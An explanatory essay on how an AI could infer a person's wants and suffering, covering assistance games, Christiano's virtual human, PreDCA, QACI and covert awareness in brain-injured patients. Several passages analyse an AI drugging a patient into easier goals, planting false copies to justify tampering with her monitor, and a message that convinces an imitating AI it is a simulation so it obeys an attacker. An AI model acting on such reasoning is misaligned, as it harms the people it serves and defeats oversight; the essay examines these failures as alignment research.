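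Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is a robot that assumes she chose her move partly to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have put the block on top, which is unambiguous, so a block at the side must mean she wants the first shape. They prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step in games where each goal can have its own distinguishing action. Other researchers have objected that such a robot depends more on people trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fisac reply that it at least responds more to what people do. But a patient who pushes a cup away because her hand is shaking might prefer a less responsive robot, since the movement doesn't reflect what she wants.

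### Opposite wants, identical behaviour

All these calculations need a number for how likely Alice is to act in some way if she wants some thing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an AI could infer without assuming any such connection. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and mistakes. If *p* is Alice's planner and *R* is her reward function, her behaviour in every possible situation is

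π = *p*(*R*)

The AI can observe π, but it has to infer both *p* and *R*. For any planner *p*, Armstrong and Mindermann define a reversed planner −*p*, which does with each reward function what *p* would do with the opposite one. So −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), and therefore

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Someone who wants pain relief and acts sensibly to get it behaves exactly like someone who wants pain and reliably does the opposite of what would bring it about. At least two other explanations also fit this behaviour.

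| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What an AI that believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from pain | Usually picks what she wants | Relieve her pain |
| Pain | Picks the opposite of what she wants | Hurt her |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits | Have no reason to help her |
| To do exactly what she does | Never makes a mistake | Treat her mistakes as what she wanted |

Watching Alice for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what she would do in every situation. Occam's razor, the usual remedy, doesn't help much either. It is the rule that simpler explanations are more probable, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs to that program, so the reversed explanation is about as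 simple as the original.

The last two explanations in the table are probably simpler than the truth, because they need little more than a description of Alice's behaviour. A true account would also have to specify how far each of her choices departs from what she wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of the behaviour needs only the prices people offered, but a true account would also have to specify how much of each price was bias. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the false explanations for programming languages that can express operations like the minus sign briefly. They conjecture that the true account is more complex, and support this with informal arguments. Even without the conjecture, the reversed explanation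 causes trouble, because if it and the true account are equally simple, the AI is left undecided between helping Alice and hurting her.

Reading her source code might break the tie. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a different Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want his money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think that his cards are better. If her code estimates her chance of winning from the cards, she wants the money. If it estimates this from Bob's confident manner, she wants Bob. But that inference works only if the variables with names like "cards" and "behaviour" represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

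### What an assumption about rationality must contain

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. The most common one in AI research is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. It makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to

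exp(β × E[*U*(*c*)])

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of the choice. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows they become more likely to choose the best option. If relief is worth 1 to Alice, no relief is worth 0 and β is 2, she chooses relief with probability 0.88. But if relief is worth −1 and β is −2, the probability is also 0.88. By allowing only positive values of β, a designer excludes the Alice who wants pain, but no observation of her behaviour could justify the restriction.

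The formula treats mistakes as random noise, but many human errors are systematic. If Alice always overestimates small risks, an AI that assumes her errors are random may conclude from her repeated refusals that she dislikes the treatments themselves. Designers could give the AI a list of known biases, but they might leave out important ones. If the AI had to learn her biases and her wants together, with no limits on what the biases could be, it would again face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

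Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest limiting the possible errors with resource-rational models, which assume that people choose about as well as they can with limited time, memory and attention. Alice might well miss a side effect mentioned at the end of a long leaflet. But to choose the worst option every time, she would have to compare her options as carefully as someone who always chose the best, so a lack of time wouldn't explain her choices.

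To close the gap, the assumptions have to specify that people tend to choose what they want, and which errors they make in which circumstances. These include errors caused by false beliefs, such as Alice's doubts about the therapy. The assumptions must also make some wants more probable than others, so that the AI starts out expecting Alice to want relief from pain, rather than just to do whatever she does. People don't fully agree about any of this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, and that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. So the AI can't settle the matter by asking Alice how rational she is.

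### Wanting what hurts

Suppose the assumptions are right, and the AI correctly infers that Alice is refusing morphine because she would rather be in pain than asleep when her daughter visits this afternoon. An AI whose utility function refers to her preferences won't give her the morphine, whereas one whose utility function refers to her pain has a reason to add it to her drip without telling her.

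Preferences and experiences are therefore different latent variables, and designers have to decide which one they mean. Assistance games are designed to infer preferences. In this example, θ could represent how much Alice minds pain compared with missing her daughter, but not how much pain she is in today. Her refusal of morphine is poor evidence of her pain, since a patient in no pain would refuse it too.

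Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have other reasons to doubt that AI should aim at preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often in response to a situation, and may have no fixed rate for trading one value for another. Alice may have no answer to how much pain an hour with her daughter is worth until she has to decide. They propose that AI instead follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. A good nurse, for example, would make sure that Alice understood what she was refusing, respect her answer and offer the morphine again later. With such standards, the AI would know how to treat a patient who wants something that hurts her, but it would still have to find out when she was in pain.

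### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Solving assistance games exactly takes an enormous amount of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Even so, most games researchers studied had about ten possible goals or fewer, until Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

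Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The human and the assistant build a house, but only the human can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the house and the human's next moves, and a separate search algorithm uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

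Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated human. To create one, they recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and in the best versions combined it with planning. Simulated humans that only maximised their reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. In tests with one imitation-based simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. If the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

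This shows that an AI can infer somebody's goal from their actions, even when there are a vast number of possible goals. But during training, a program compared every block with the actual plan. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots similarly, with a simulated user and a second language model that knows the user's task and judges whether the assistant completed it. A model judging Alice's pain would have no known answer, like the plan, to check against.

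Newer work uses conversation instead of blocks. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed θ with a set of goals written in ordinary language, which can grow or shrink as the user talks. A user who asks for cake ingredients may later add that the cake is for 12 people and must contain no dairy. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports a test of their method on a simulated task. The method's best guess about the human's goal was right 56.69% of the time, compared with 56.38% for a small language model alone, and the method made slightly more mistakes per interaction.

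*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its actions enough to justify bothering the user. It doesn't ask questions whose answers wouldn't change its actions, however much they would reveal. On household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications the longer they reasoned.

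Language models played the users in those household tests. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with simulated users may fail with real people. A simulated Alice would complain of pain when the language model expected a patient to, but the real Alice might keep quiet.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants, without inferring a reward. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. For Alice, this approach would favour giving her control of the morphine pump, which helps only while she can press the button.

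### A pointer or a frozen copy

The definition of the 2016 game gives the robot a permanent goal that refers to the human's reward. A trained network has to acquire its goal from training, usually from signals such as users' feedback. It might acquire a pointer to whatever Alice wants, or a copy of what she wanted during training. If she wanted as much morphine as possible throughout training, an AI with either goal would behave the same way during that time. When she later wants to stay awake for her daughter, an AI with the pointer gives her less morphine, but an AI with the copy keeps giving her as much as possible, even if it understands that she has changed her mind.

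The pointer is the simpler of the two, so training that favours simple goals should favour it. But a network may well form concepts like comfort and suffering before it forms the concept of what a particular person wants, and its goals could become fixed on those earlier concepts.

AssistanceZero's results are only slightly relevant to this. The part of the network that predicted the house tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to add a penalty to prevent overfitting. The finished assistant helped people build houses it had never seen, which it couldn't have done by copying houses from its training. But no player's plan changed during a session, so the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would adapt to someone who changed her mind.

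Designers could train an AI on people whose preferences change, so that an AI relying on a fixed copy of those preferences would score badly. In Ma and colleagues' game, the user's goals can change, and the reward is the number of her current goals that are satisfied. An agent trying to maximise this number could also raise it by persuading her to adopt many easy goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a similar temptation can arise even when the AI thinks a changed goal is probably not what the person really wants. Say that leaving Alice alone is worth 10 by her original goal. The AI could instead give her a drug that makes her pursue something easier. It thinks there is a 0.05 chance that the new goal would be her real one, in which case the result is worth 20. Otherwise the result is worth 9.8 by her original goal. The drug's expected value is

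0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 9.8 = 10.31

so the AI gives her the drug. They add that if a person is not fully rational, an AI that serves her preferences also gains by taking over her decisions.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game in which the hidden parameter can be different in every round, which suits pain better than a fixed θ does. They give efficient learning methods for both players that, over many rounds, earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. However, the assistant sees the reward after every round, so on Alice's ward it would need some signal of how well she had fared. The guarantee also requires the whole sequence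 of parameters to be fixed before the game begins. They prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn when the parameter can depend on earlier rounds, as it would here, because Alice's pain today depends partly on what the AI gave her yesterday.

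## Reconstructing a person from records: Christiano, Kosoy and Leake

An assistance game labels Alice's actions as hers before play begins. Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Tamsin Leake have each tried to avoid needing this label by writing a mathematical definition that would identify a particular person from stored data or from her place in the past. The definitions rely on a rule that weighs every possible explanation of the evidence by its simplicity, and none of them contains her source code.

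### The universal prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior whose hypotheses are computer programs, with more weight on the shorter ones. A program that is *n* bits long gets a weight of

2⁻ⁿ

so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the universal prior, and it leaves out no pattern that a computer could produce. AIXI weighs its explanations in this way.

To learn from evidence, the agent discards every program that the evidence contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a year of Alice's records leaves three programs, which are 1,000, 1,003 and 1,010 bits long. The second is an eighth as probable as the first, and the third is about a thousandth as probable as the first. After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.888, 0.111 and 0.001. If the shortest program predicts that Alice will refuse morphine tomorrow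 and the other two predict that she will accept it, the probability that she refuses is 0.89.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, and enough evidence usually outweighs that. But evidence can't distinguish between programs that make the same predictions about everything in the records. If their predictions differ about something that never happened, such as Alice's answer to a question nobody asked her, the choice of language may decide which answer counts as hers.

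### Christiano's virtual human

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gives a formal version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that designers who can't write down what is good can instead describe a process that would work it out. In Christiano's version, the process is a person thinking. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, the AI's goal is whatever a virtual human would report as his values if he had a huge amount of computing power and could make copies of himself. The virtual human is the simplest system that matches high-resolution data about a real person.

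With the universal prior, "simplest system that matches" becomes a calculation. Let *x* be everything that reached Alice during the recording and *y* everything she did in response. The probability of a program *p* is then proportional to

2^(−length of *p*) × P(*y* | *x*, *p*)

where the second factor is the probability that *p* would have responded as she did. What "Alice" would do in some new situation is the weighted prediction of all the programs that survive.

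This defines a goal exactly, although nobody can calculate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which takes one line to define but which nobody could count. The AI would have to estimate the result, so it would not need a running copy of Alice. Anything it learned about her could improve the estimate.

One worry was that an AI with such a goal might influence the virtual human into reporting values that were easy to satisfy. The proposed safeguard was to give him no input from the AI. The AI could still influence him if he chose to imagine what it wanted and gave in, so the safeguard also depends on how he thinks.

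### What the records must contain

The records need to include Alice's inputs as well as her outputs, because a list of her answers is useless without the questions. They also need enough detail to outweigh the higher prior probability of crude models. Suppose a crude model of Alice is 1,000 bits shorter than an accurate one and so has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the prior weight. If the accurate model always predicts her yes-or-no choices and the crude one gives each answer a probability of one half, each recorded choice halves that ratio. After 1,000 choices the two models are equally probable, and after 1,010 the accurate one is about a thousand times more probable.

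Learning everything about Alice this way would take much longer. If each of her brain's 100 trillion synapses stored one bit that nothing else could predict, she would have to answer a yes-or-no question every second for about three million years. This estimate is crude, and much of this detail may never affect anything she says, but it explains why Christiano's proposal calls for high-resolution data, which could include brain scans, and not just a diary.

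Some people objected that minds are fragile, so a slightly wrong model would be worthless. The reply was that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a wrong model soon makes a wrong prediction and the data rule it out. This works only for errors that show up in the records, so an error that affects only how Alice would think after two hundred years in a virtual room would go undetected.

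*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that every decision about what to model is also an ethical decision. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, so a designer might leave it out. But the capacity to go hungry may be part of why people sympathise with each other. Christiano's method avoids some of these decisions, because the designers collect data and the prior selects the model. The designers still choose what to record and how long the virtual human thinks.

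### Would the same behaviour mean the same experience?

Suppose Alice is stoical and never shows pain while the recorders are running. One program matches her behaviour by computing pain and then a decision to hide it, while another matches it without computing pain at all. If the second program is shorter, the prior gives it a higher probability, and the reconstructed Alice feels no pain.

Better records might prevent this. If they show her avoiding hot pans and asking for an anaesthetic at the dentist, a short program that explains this behaviour may need to include something like pain. If they also include brain scans, the program must reproduce her brain activity too, which rules out more candidates. But even a program that matched both her behaviour and her scans would, like her source code, have no labels showing which parts correspond to her experiences.

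Some philosophers think a system's computation determines its experiences. If so, a program that performed the same computation as Alice's brain would have the same experiences, but a program that gave the same answers through a different computation might not. Leuenberger (2021) disagrees. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, he argues that functionally equivalent minds can differ in how much conscious experience they have, and that a realistic digital emulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than a biological brain. His argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured the difference. If he is right, an AI could know everything Alice's brain computes and still misjudge how much she suffers.

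This does little damage to Christiano's proposal, because he wants the virtual human's conclusions, not its feelings, and an accurate imitation that felt nothing would report the same values. It matters much more if the AI is supposed to use the reconstruction to learn how much pain the real Alice is in.

### A universe as the shortest description of Alice

Christiano found problems with this approach before he published the proposal. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) points out that in a deterministic universe with simple laws, the shortest program that matches a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe. For Alice, the program would run the laws of physics from the beginning and then read off what happens at her bedside. Specifying a position and a moment in the observable universe takes fewer than 1,000 bits, even in the smallest units of length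 and time that physicists use. A separate description of her brain would probably be far longer.

A program that simulates the universe predicts Alice well but doesn't isolate her. The designers wanted a function they could give new inputs, such as a quiet room and a very fast computer. The program contains only the inputs she actually received, and nothing in it marks the boundary between her and the hospital.

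It also lets other agents influence the definition. Christiano argues that someone with much greater resources who simulated a person could control her surroundings and so shape what she appeared to say. He later extended this argument to the universal prior itself. Some short programs produce universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior for important decisions and that their own universe is one of its hypotheses. They could then write out a perfect copy of Alice's records in some conspicuous place, followed by whatever they want her to "say" next. A program that runs their universe and reads from that place would fit all the evidence.

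Whether the true explanation is more probable than this program depends on which is shorter. A hospital camera isn't anywhere special in our universe, so specifying its position takes many bits, whereas the forgers can choose a place that takes few. If the true explanation took 300 bits and theirs took 270, theirs would be about a billion times more probable. (These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) The forgers can't copy every possible record, so they would concentrate on the most important ones, and the record that defines a powerful AI's goal would be an obvious target.

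### A message to an AI that imitates its user

Christiano works through a more concrete version in Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*. An AI does 99% of tasks as it predicts its user would, and the user does the other 1% herself. The AI then receives a message telling it to run a program that creates *N* copies of the AI in its exact present state. In those copies, the user is replaced by another program that always obeys the message. The message adds that such an attack may already be under way, in which case the AI may be one of the copies.

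The real user would delete the message. But the AI has to predict what "the user" would do in its own situation, so it needs the probability that it is a copy. If *q* is the probability that somebody is running the copies, one way of counting gives

*q* × *N* / (*q* × *N* + 1)

With a million copies and a *q* of only 0.001, the result is 0.999. The AI then predicts that its user would obey, so it obeys, although its only goal is to do what she would do.

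Christiano thinks that defining the user by her source code instead of her position at the keyboard wouldn't fully solve the problem, even if the designers had an efficient emulation of her brain. If the emulation is too slow to run often, the AI has to rely on its beliefs about what the emulation would do, and it must be able to rule out that an attacker has altered the code. Parts of the AI that predict their own training signals could also go wrong in the same way. Having Alice's code would therefore help, but the AI would still need evidence that the code was hers.

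Christiano suggests several other defences. One is a watchdog that calls the user whenever there is more than a 0.0001% chance that she would consider an action a critical failure. The watchdog could be almost certain that it was in a simulation and still call her, as long as it assigned a probability of at least about one in a million to being outside. That is roughly the probability of 20 heads in a row, so modest evidence of being outside could be enough. He has more hope for methods that would let people see how an AI reasons and build one that ignores the possibility of being a copy.

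He concludes that the problem is probably not a deal-breaker, because there are many possible defences and weaker systems should show signs of it long before a catastrophe. In the discussion of *an argument against indirect normativity*, one participant agreed that a remote attacker could take over an AI by blackmail, but replied that this applies to many AIs, not only those with indirectly defined goals. That makes the objection less specific to Christiano's proposal, but just as serious for it.

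### PreDCA: finding the agent who came first

Kosoy's approach first changes how the AI describes the world. An agent like AIXI tries to explain its own observations, so besides the laws of physics it needs a bridge rule, which connects the physical state of the world to what its sensors receive. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* argues that the bridge rule probably takes longer to describe than the laws themselves. A forger's universe might need only a shorter one. In Kosoy's theory, the AI's hypotheses describe the whole world from outside, including the AI, so the theory doesn't favour a world just because a short rule would connect it to the AI's observations.

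Kosoy's protocol is called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). Each of the AI's hypotheses covers both the physical world and the results of computations, including results the AI hasn't worked out. To find out whether a program is running somewhere, the AI checks whether the world would look different if the program had a different output. For example, if we knew exactly which program suffering was, we could imagine that it also produced a goldfish every time it ran, and if the world would then contain extra goldfish, it contains suffering.

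That would be an ideal test for Alice, and it would work even if she never groaned. But someone would have to define suffering as a program, and that is the part of her source code that the designers most clearly lack.

PreDCA doesn't depend on having one, because it looks for preferences. It measures how good an agent is at pursuing a possible utility function *U* by asking how often a randomly chosen policy (a complete rule for how to act) would do at least as well. The probability that the agent has that utility function is then proportional to

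2^(−K(*U*)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by *U*)

where K(*U*) is the length of the shortest program for *U*. A goal is more probable if it is simple and if few random policies would have served it as well as the agent's own. The table applies this to a patient who has made 60 yes-or-no choices, again with invented numbers.

| What Alice might want | Chance that a random policy does at least as well | Length of the goal in bits | Relative weight |
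|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from pain | 1 in 2²⁰ | 12 | 2⁸ = 256 |
| Pain | Almost 1 | 13 | 2⁻¹³, about 0.0001 |
| To do exactly what she does | 1 in 2⁶⁰ | 70 | 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.001 |

The formula nearly rules out the possibility that Alice wants pain and always chooses wrongly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour and simplicity alone can't rule this out. The formula does so by assuming that agents tend to be good at getting what they want. Oesterheld's search for preferences in physics makes a similar assumption.

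The goal in the last row, "to do exactly what she does", can still outweigh "relief from pain". Suppose Alice makes 40 more choices that have nothing to do with pain. A random policy now has only 1 chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of matching all her choices, so the weight of "to do exactly what she does" rises to 2³⁰, about a billion, while the weight of "relief from pain" stays at 256. One reader objected more generally that if random policies choose uniformly among all sequences of actions, and a person performs more actions than the number of bits needed to describe her brain, the best-fitting goal is to act exactly as that brain would. The result therefore depends on how the formula weighs random policies.

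### Who counts as the user

The AI looks for its user among its precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. If Alice switched it on, she is a precursor. So are the engineers, the hospital director who paid for it and perhaps the electrician. The classification step applies further criteria to remove unsuitable candidates, particularly distant aliens who might want to pose as the user. If several candidates remain, the AI combines their utility functions.

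This method identifies a person by history rather than by name or face, so it would still pick out Alice if she moved to another bed or if the AI later met her double. But it is better suited to an AI that Alice starts herself than to one that arrives from a factory to look after her. A patient who is unconscious when the hospital installs the AI could not have prevented the installation, so she isn't a precursor. The designers would need to have the AI started by someone else who wanted Alice to be well, and its utility function would then refer to Alice through that person's preferences.

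"The user" also means the person as she was at one moment before the AI existed, so the AI gains nothing by changing what she wants later. The drawback, as with any frozen copy of a person's wants, is that a later change of mind counts only if at that moment she wanted the AI to follow her later requests.

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* doubts that the mathematics could separate people's values from their biases, because the biases are so numerous and systematic. It also questions the method for identifying which computations are running, though it accepts that Kosoy knows about the technical difficulties and that later work may fix them. Some parts of the protocol were much more developed than others when she presented it. One reader asked how a physical computer could run it, and the answer was that the AI would keep improving its guesses about quantities it couldn't calculate.

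### QACI: a file as a set of coordinates

Leake, who worked on AI alignment at Orthogonal, worried that PreDCA might pick out the wrong part of the user's mind. Her alternative, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), finds two files instead of a mind. If Alice were the user, it would work as follows.

1. The AI's program generates a large random file, the question, and sends it to Alice's computer. Until it gets a reply, it does nothing else.
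2. Alice opens the file, thinks for a day and sends back a file of her own, the answer.
3. The rest of the program starts. Its goal depends on what she would have answered if the question had been different.

The real question is meaningless and only marks a place in history. The imagined question might ask for a utility function that represents human values. One day is too short to answer that, so Leake suggests using each answer as the next question until an answer begins with an agreed phrase and contains a finished piece of mathematics. Each imagined day begins with the notes, and perhaps the software, from the day before.

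The AI doesn't need Alice's code for this either. It can simulate her day in detail or make rough guesses, depending on how much it values accuracy. Its goal depends on what she would really have answered, so a convenient but false guess doesn't help it. A detailed simulation might itself be a person who suffers, possibly thousands of times over. Leake replies that if the scheme gives the AI good values, those values will also apply to what happens inside its own computations.

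### The core of the formalisation

Leake and Persson turned this into mathematics. Their main tool finds a "blob", meaning a string of bits stored somewhere in the physical world. It consists of two programs:

*f*(*ω*) = (*b*, *τ*)

*g*(*b′*, *τ*) = *ω′*

The program *f* takes a complete state of the world *ω* and splits it into the blob *b* and everything else, *τ*. The program *g* puts the world back together with a different blob *b′* in the same place. To count as a location, the pair must work for every possible blob of the same length. Each pair gets a weight proportional to

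simplicity of *f* and *g* × past shared by *ω* and *ω′* / running time

The method therefore gives more weight to quick, simple ways of reading a disk than to contrived ones, and more weight to swaps that leave history unchanged than to those that alter it. It doesn't penalize complexity in the rest of the world, *τ*, so it doesn't have to describe Alice.

To answer an imagined question *q′*, the method puts *q′* in place of the real question and looks for a reply in the future of that altered world. Nobody knows in advance what the reply says, so there has to be a way of recognising it. Leake and Persson use a signature:

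signed reply = hash(*r*, *q′*) followed by *r*

Here *r* is the text of the reply, and the hash is a fixed-length string that takes a lot of computation to produce from *r* and *q′*. Bits that merely resemble a reply are very unlikely to begin with the right hash, and a reply to another question will have the wrong one.

The reply must mathematically define a score between 0 and 1 for each action. The AI's goal is the average of these scores over all possible worlds, locations and replies, weighted by probability. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a form of bargaining, to make threats less effective. Two more large files, one from before the question and one from after it, describe the AI and its surroundings and help locate the AI.

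These formulas refer to whatever turned the question into the answer in that room on that day, and they never mention Alice. If her nephew wrote the answer, the AI's goal is what he would have said.

### Thirty-three bits and a longer file

The question must be long enough to distinguish Alice from everyone else. A 33-bit number can take about 8.6 billion values, which is enough to give each of the world's eight billion people a different one, but only if someone assigns the numbers without repeats. If everyone had a random 33-bit number, there would be a 61% chance that at least one other person shared Alice's. With 100 random bits, the chance falls to less than one in 10²⁰, and QACI's question would be far longer than 100 bits.

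Making the question longer makes an accidental match less likely but doesn't protect against copying, because a copy includes every bit. A backup of Alice's disk contains the same question, and so does a simulation of her day or a forgery by somebody who has read the file.

Leake distinguishes two ways the method could settle on the wrong location. In the first, accidental mislocation, nobody is trying to deceive the AI, but replacing the bits doesn't do what the designers intended. Suppose the method finds the question in a backup made the day after Alice read it. Changing the backup can't change what she wrote. The signature should reveal the error, because her old answer doesn't carry the hash for the new question. But Leake and Persson rescale the replies for each location of the question, so that a location doesn't lose weight just because its reply is hard to find. This rescaling could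 also give a few stray, improbable "replies" at a bad location that location's full weight.

In adversarial mislocation, someone deliberately plants false locations. The AI itself might do this by filling its surroundings with easily found copies in which Alice approves of whatever is easiest to do. With invented numbers, the real Alice might score treating her at 0.8 and tampering with her monitor at 0.1, while the false Alice scores them at 0 and 1.

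| Weight on the false location | Score for treating | Score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The AI switches to tampering once the false location has more than about 41% of the weight, so the real location doesn't need all of it.

Leake and Persson's main defence is to give later states less weight. The weight falls with roughly the square of the time that has passed, so an answer that comes a year after the question initially gets about 1/133,000 of the weight of one that comes after a day. For each pair of programs, the method then keeps only the matching states with the highest weight. Copies the AI made next year would therefore not outweigh the original, however many there were, if the same programs found both.

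This doesn't help if the false location comes first or belongs to a different world. If someone simulated Alice's history from the beginning, the simulated Alice would open the file at the same point in that history, and being earliest would no longer distinguish the real room from the simulated one. Leake and Persson mention simulations that an attacker has hijacked. They wonder whether scoring whole outcomes instead of actions would lead the AI to disregard worlds where it has little influence, but say it isn't clear that this would work.

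### Definitions that nobody can calculate

No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, because doing so requires determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this. Christiano's and Leake's definitions both depend on such a prior. PreDCA needs the length of the shortest program for each utility function, which is incomputable for the same reason.

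The usual reply is that an agent can act on an estimate of what the definition specifies, as people often do with things they can't calculate. But somebody has to judge whether the AI's estimates are good, and no one could check a guess about what Alice would write after a thousand imagined days. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that an AI that optimises a function close to the intended one may produce a very different world from the one its designers wanted.

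None of the three proposals has been implemented. Christiano never considered his an adequate solution, and he later proposed approval-directed agents, which choose the action they expect an overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. This approach no longer tries to define a person's values in advance. Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details of QACI, but their formalisation assumes an AI that reliably pursues whatever score it is given, and it doesn't fully define the expensive hash.

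Even a finished QACI would determine only what Alice would have said on the day of the question. She couldn't have known then how much pain she would be in a month later. She could at most write instructions for finding out, such as "ask me, and if I can't answer, look at my face". The AI would then still have to infer her state from evidence, though it would be following instructions from the one person entitled to give them. A newborn, or a patient who had lost the use of language, could not write such instructions.

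## Patients who cannot report: how well evidence tracks suffering

Doctors who treat newborns and patients without language know which person they are treating, and they seldom have to worry that someone has tampered with the monitor, as the AI in Alice's room might. Their only doubt is about state reading, that is, how much the patient is suffering. Researchers have measured how often the available evidence is misleading.

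### Following a command without moving

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a brain injury. Such patients wake and open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in an fMRI scanner, which detects brain activity through changes in blood flow, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, each task increased blood flow in her brain much as it did in healthy volunteers. Doctors now use the term cognitive motor dissociation for patients who can follow a command in thought but give no outward sign of it.

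*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how common it is from pooled data on 353 brain-injured adults at six centres. Examiners tested each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within a week of this test, the patient also received commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during fMRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. Researchers used automated analyses to look for the brain responses that the commands should produce.

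| Bedside diagnosis | Visibly follows commands or speaks? | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | No | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, lower level | No | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, higher level | Yes | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | Yes | 35 | 17 (49%) |

Sixty of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands (25%) were following them covertly. The share ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients differently, so 25% may not hold elsewhere.

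The tests also missed 69 of the 112 patients (62%) who visibly followed commands or spoke. Bodien and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tasks require minutes of attention and memory, patients' alertness fluctuates, and the analyses are strict to avoid false positives. fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more often than chance. A negative result is therefore weak evidence against awareness, though a positive result is good evidence for it. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient who failed a similar test and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

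If the tests never gave a false positive and missed the same share of capable patients in the unresponsive group as in the visibly responsive group, about 65% of the unresponsive patients could follow commands. Nobody can check that estimate, because researchers can only measure the miss rate in patients who respond visibly.

### What awareness leaves open about pain

A patient who imagines tennis on request has understood a sentence, remembered it and kept up the effort. She might be comfortable or in agony while doing this. Bodien and colleagues did not test for pain, and their tasks would not reveal it.

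Failing the task also doesn't suggest that a patient feels no pain. The task requires language and sustained attention, which feeling pain may not, and no newborn could pass it. In 1994 a task force of medical societies stated that patients in a persistent vegetative state could not be conscious of pain. Hawkins, a doctor who specialises in palliative care for brain-injured patients, thinks the statement went too far. Doctors often misdiagnose the vegetative state, and scientists don't agree on which brain structures are sufficient for pain. Some think structures below the cortex are also involved in feelings, in which case damage to the cortex would not rule out suffering.

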